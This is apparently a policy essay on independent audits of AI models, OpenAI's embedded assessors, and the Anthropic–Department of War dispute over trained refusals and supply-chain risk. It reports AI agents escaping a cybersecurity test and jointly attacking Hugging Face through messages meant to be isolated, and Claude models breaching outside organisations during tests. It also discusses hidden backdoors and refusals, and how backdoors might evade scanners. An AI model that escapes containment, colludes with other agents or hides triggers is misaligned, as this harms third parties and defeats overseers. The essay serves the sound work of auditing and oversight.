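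Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "urgency of this work", but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR, which would use its own funds. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR appears to do better than Accenture on the letter's three terms, but none of them covers friendships or former colleagues, and the field is so small that almost every competent evaluator has such ties.

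### METR at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much a small team can do in a short time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to find out how. METR, which took no payment, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

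OpenAI first allowed the team two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each of the three team members would have had to read nearly 3,900 messages and files a day to get through them all in that time. They gave much of the work to AI agents, which their report said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or hard to understand. An auditor who uses AI agents to check an AI system also has to trust whoever made the agents.

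In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

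Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information the evaluator needs. Either way, the dismissals may make interviews less useful, since even an evaluator with access to every employee learns little if they are all afraid to answer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties.

### The November terms

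OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Zvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they talk to |
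| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; may not publish results on models that stay inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

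OpenAI's assessors see much less than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. She says only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

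Some of the limits are defensible, because internal messages contain personal matters and trade secrets, and an assessor may later work for a competitor. Apollo's terms on publication are also better than the critics suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it can prove it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, and readers of the report could learn a good deal from a list of such refusals.

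The larger gap, as Zvi observes, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's than an auditor's. Zvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

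Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation of the company would not give it the final say over so much of the content. Most financial audits would also fail that standard, because managers negotiate the scope and the fee. But financial auditors have a legal right to see the books, while OpenAI's assessors have only the access they negotiated with the company.

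A court can go further than any of them, because a plaintiff can ask a judge to order a company to hand over its messages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same month, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they usually happen after the damage.

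### Who qualifies, who pays and who sees the report

Much of the American legislation concerns who may call themselves an auditor. In September 2026 the governor of California signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, the policy group that developed the idea of such organisations, wants governments to license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would bring verification organisations into federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Californian bills, and OpenAI told a sponsor of the federal bill that it favoured the provision on these organisations.

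Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight evaluators would depend on large developers for their income and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence alone is a weak remedy, as accreditation was in Gujarat. A licence would help more if the authority that issues it also chose the auditor, or at least withdrew licences from auditors who failed back-checks. A register at least lets the hospital's inspector check whether an auditor exists and has a history.

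Developers of general-purpose models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. Its 2025 safety chapter requires external evaluators of models with systemic risk to have expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate security. They must also agree to protect confidential information.

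The Code seems to have been written with a shortage of qualified evaluators in mind. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's own, while the public gets at most a summary. The Code doesn't set up a common fund, so a developer can pick an evaluator and pay it directly, as plants did in Gujarat before the trial. None of this applies to the hospital's small model, which is far below the threshold for systemic risk.

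*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from its members. Such a body could collect the money and assign the auditors, which would bring it closer to the Gujarat design than any other current proposal. But the companies it audits might also control it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded evaluators, warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

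After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now checks cars and medical devices. Insurance probably helped keep the inspectors honest, because an insurer pays when an approved boiler explodes. An auditor who had to share the cost of a patient's injury would have a similar reason to look carefully.

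*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and software security researchers commonly allow 90 days, but it is much less reasonable while doctors are relying on the faulty model. The assessor should set the deadline in advance, keep the right to warn users at once, and never let the developer decide when a repair is finished.

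### The auditor as a recipient

Every auditor who receives a model is another party who can lose it, leak it or let it do harm. If each auditor had a 2% chance per year of losing a developer's weights, five independent auditors would raise the annual chance of at least one loss to almost 10%. Using more auditors makes it harder for a developer to capture them all, but it also increases the chance that a thief will find a careless one. Auditors can avoid most of this trade-off by working on the developer's premises or in an enclave.

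Tests can also harm outsiders. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in any test. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR.

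A developer, a testing firm and a cloud host may each control part of a test environment, and after an accident each can blame the others. Their contract should therefore name one party to confirm before every test that the model cannot reach anything outside the environment, and one to monitor the test, with the power to stop it. It should also specify who notifies the victims of an accident. Whoever designed the test should not investigate the accident.

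The hospital's model writes letters and has no tools for breaking into computers, so its audit is far less dangerous. The inspector could still do harm by running her tests on the live system, where an invented patient's letter might end up in a real patient's file. She should use a separate copy of the system with no connection to the hospital's records, and compare hashes to confirm that its files match the live system's.

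## When the operator doubts the producer's intentions

An audit describes a model as it was when it was tested, but the developer may keep some power over it afterwards. The developer could fall out with the hospital, change its policies or come under pressure from a government. The hospital would then want to know whether the developer could switch the model off, change its answers or stop it from doing certain work.

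### Four kinds of power after the handover

A producer with remote access to the running model can read its inputs, alter it or shut it down. This access requires a network connection, so an operator with its own copy can prevent it. The weights are a file and can't open a connection, so any connection has to come from the software that runs them. The hospital can run that software behind a firewall that admits only requests from doctors' computers, and can check the firewall's records for attempted outbound connections. If it rents the servers, it also needs to trust their owner or get an attestation from the hardware. If it buys answers over a network, the developer runs the model and keeps full control of it.

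Updates let a producer change the model with the operator's cooperation. An operator that holds the files decides whether to install a new version, and it can compare hashes to check that the files haven't changed without its consent. But an operator that refuses every update keeps the old model's faults, and a producer can also pressure an operator by withholding an update it needs.

Refusals trained into the model come with the weights, so a firewall can't block them. The hospital might find that its model won't draft a letter about an opioid overdose because the developer trained it to avoid discussing drug misuse. Ordinary tests will reveal frequent refusals, but they could easily miss a secret refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, which would be a backdoor. An operator with the weights can try to remove refusals by training the model further, although its licence may forbid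 this and the altered model would need a new audit.

Licence terms are the easiest to check, because the hospital can read them before it signs. But they have no effect on the model. If the licence forbids diagnosis and the doctors ask for one anyway, the model will still answer. The developer could then sue or refuse to supply the next version, but only if it found out.

| Power | Can the operator check it alone? | Can the operator block it alone? |
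|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, by cutting the connection |
| Updates | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes, but it keeps the old model's faults |
| Trained refusals | Only those that its tests bring out | Partly, by training the model further |
| Licence terms | Yes, by reading them | No, except by choosing another product |

An operator with its own copy of the model can rule out remote access more easily than it can rule out a trained refusal, even though remote access sounds the most alarming. This difference was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the American military.

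### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

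The licence for Claude Gov allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its target without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote the existing laws.

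The Department held that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

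Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### The fear of a shutdown

The Department's case for the Californian designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. He also feared that the model would "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

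The Department pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking with a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

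Anthropic answered the memo with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. They stated that once Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a main contractor, the company can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what the Department's staff type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

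The declarations also said that a deployed model is static, so it doesn't drift. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement because it can't patch the model like ordinary software. Before the Department approves each replacement, the Department and the cloud companies that host Claude test it with prompts that resemble the intended work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

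The Department offered no evidence against any of this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the Department's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern". They now described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

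The government made the same retreat in Washington. In a brief quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic accused Hegseth of abandoning a "demonstrably false premise". That is Anthropic's description of its opponent, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also reports that the government gave up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

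The Department still has some reason to fear that its tests could miss a refusal Anthropic had deliberately hidden, for the same reasons that an inspector can miss a backdoor. But the same fear applies to any supplier, and the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance whatever the contract said. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" wouldn't have removed the risk, and a competitor that accepted the clause could hide something just as easily.

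### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and defended them in months of polite emails. She held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

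She also found that the Department had skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required. It had to explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered, but it didn't. The obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the contract talks. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product.

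Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her order leaves the Department free to choose another supplier.

### The Washington ruling

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. That section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use.

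Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function when it trains the model to refuse tasks. Anthropic admits that it does this, so the court didn't have to predict anything. RedState quotes Katsas as calling the manipulation a "certainty" while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". The National Law Review explains that the majority read the statute as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

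The designation survived even though the fear of a shutdown had gone. The court relied instead on the times when Claude had refused government requests, and on the Department's doubts about whether Claude would perform as needed after the dispute over the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

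Katsas also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Department could have reviewed each of its uses of Claude separately, but the court allowed it to choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Department had kept working with it.

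The two rulings are compatible on the law because the statutes are worded differently, but they are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington found no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion. To keep Claude out of the Department's systems, the government needed the courts to uphold only one of its two designations.

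### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, because it takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

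According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition. The summary appears to be missing a "not". That argument would have given her no reason to dissent on the meaning of the statute, and at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor.

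The practical argument for the majority's reading is that a soldier who depends on Claude needs to know whether it will do the task, and a well-meant refusal can be as dangerous as a malicious one. But producers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the government could designate most producers. The National Law Review extends the point to ordinary software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying can "deny" the government its product, and one that can send updates can "manipulate" it. A label that could apply to so many suppliers does little to help a buyer identify the trustworthy ones.

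On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers such petitions generally unlikely to succeed, but thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

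For now the exclusion stands, and it applies to much more than the Department's own computers. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the Department tells them to. It's unclear whether this includes, say, an accounting program with Claude built in.

### What technical proof could have settled

The Department could have resolved its fear of a shutdown within days by using network records to confirm that its servers accepted no connection from Anthropic, and hashes to confirm that the weights in use were still the ones it had approved. This would have been better evidence than Anthropic's sworn statement, which is still a producer's word about itself. Lin thought that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Department had raised the concern with it before acting.

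The Department already controlled updates through its approval process. It could strengthen this control by keeping the old version ready for use and giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose the old version refuses 2 of 1,000 realistic requests and the new one refuses 12. If both versions were equally likely to refuse, a difference that large would appear by chance only about once in 80 comparisons, so the Department would have good reason to reject the new version or demand an explanation.

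Testing can also measure open refusals, within limits. If a model refuses none of 3,000 realistic requests, its true refusal rate is probably below one in 1,000. But a force that sends it 100,000 requests during a campaign could still get up to 100 refusals, and some might come at a bad moment.

Anthropic's way of training makes this harder. A buyer can test a fixed list of forbidden tasks one by one. Anthropic has such a list for a few dangers, including biological and nuclear weapons. For the rest, it uses a "constitution" of general principles to train Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm. The result may depend on how somebody words a request, so nobody can list in advance everything the model will refuse. This supports the Department's side. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao both raised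 Claude's unpredictability at the hearing, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

No available test can rule out a refusal that a producer has deliberately hidden. The Department could have asked to search the training data, to place an evaluator inside Anthropic during training, and to have the data committed in advance. These measures would have made a hidden refusal harder to install and easier to trace after an incident. But Anthropic was no more suspect than its competitors, so the Department would have had to demand the same from all of them.

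Proofs could have helped least with the two restrictions that started the dispute. According to the California court, the usage policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see whether the Department obeyed it. A test could have shown whether Claude Gov's training would also make it refuse the restricted tasks. If it didn't, the dispute was only about a contractual promise. It is for legislators and courts to decide whether a company may set conditions on how an army uses its product, and hashes have no bearing on that decision.

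The hospital would be in a similar position if its developer's licence forbade using the model for diagnosis. It could show an inspector that the developer can't access the model and that the model does diagnose when asked, but it would still be breaking its contract.

### National origin as a stand-in for trust

An operator that can't check a producer's intentions may judge it by its country of origin instead. American supply-chain law partly began this way. In 2010 Congress worried that the globalisation of the computer industry had left the military open to attack, and it then passed the provision that became section 3252. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2026 the Department used the same provision against an American company to which it had granted a Top Secret clearance after 18 months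 of vetting. Section 4713 applies to "any person", so its definition doesn't depend on origin.

From a model's origin, an operator can judge which government could put pressure on the developer and whether the operator could realistically sue if something went wrong, but can't learn anything about the files themselves. The hospitals in China that announced they were using DeepSeek had chosen a domestic model. If a hospital in Ohio downloaded the same release, it would be using a foreign model, but the hash and the score on a test of emergency triage would be identical.

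Origin is therefore best treated as a starting estimate that evidence can change. For an inspector who scans a model for backdoors with a tool that never raises a false alarm,

odds after a clean scan = odds before the scan × chance that the scan misses a backdoor

Suppose an operator puts the chance of a backdoor at 5% for a model from a developer whose government she distrusts and at 0.5% for a domestic one, and her scan misses 12% of backdoors. A clean scan lowers the chance to about one in 160 for the foreign model and one in 1,700 for the domestic one. An unscanned domestic model has a one in 200 chance, so a rule that banned the scanned foreign model but admitted the unscanned domestic one would rest on a very small difference in risk. If she scans both, the foreign model is still about ten times as likely to have a backdoor, because the scan reduces both estimates by the same factor.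 The scan would miss more than 12% of backdoors if the developer had tuned them against the scanner.

Supporters of open models can object that a model's origin shouldn't matter when anyone can download the weights, inspect them and run them offline. They are right about remote access and updates. A copy on an isolated machine can't send patients' records abroad, and its developer can't change it or switch it off. A government has a stronger case for banning a foreign developer's online service than for banning its published weights, because the service sends patients' records abroad and the developer can change the model at any time.

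The objection is weaker for behaviour trained into the weights. Although anyone can read the weights, nobody can yet interpret them well enough to rule out a hidden trigger. Isolating the model also doesn't stop its answers from reaching people, and a letter that recommends the wrong drug does the same harm even if the model that wrote it was offline. If the hospital's programmers used the model to write software, any hidden flaw it put in the code would end up on connected machines.

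A government that evaluates foreign models should run the published weights on its own machines. It should also put domestic models through the same tests, so that readers can tell whether a fault is specific to foreign models. The results should list different kinds of faults separately. If outsiders can easily trick a model into obeying malicious instructions, its users are at risk, but a careless developer can produce this weakness as easily as a hostile one. Politically slanted answers are better evidence of outside influence, though they may matter little to an operator who uses the model to write discharge letters.

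American courts have asked for evidence and a hearing even where origin is the official reason for a restriction. The government had put the company Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which automatically disqualified it from certain federal contracts. In August 2026, as Lin recounts, the D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have notified Hesai, disclosed the unclassified evidence and let it reply. But the court left the listing in place and sent the case back to the government.

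If the hospital's developer is foreign, the inspector could require an isolated server and broader tests. She could also ask the hospital to run a second model from a producer in another country and show doctors every letter in which the two models recommend different drugs. Two producers with no common interest are unlikely to favour the same manufacturer on purpose, though both may have trained their models on the same poisoned web page.
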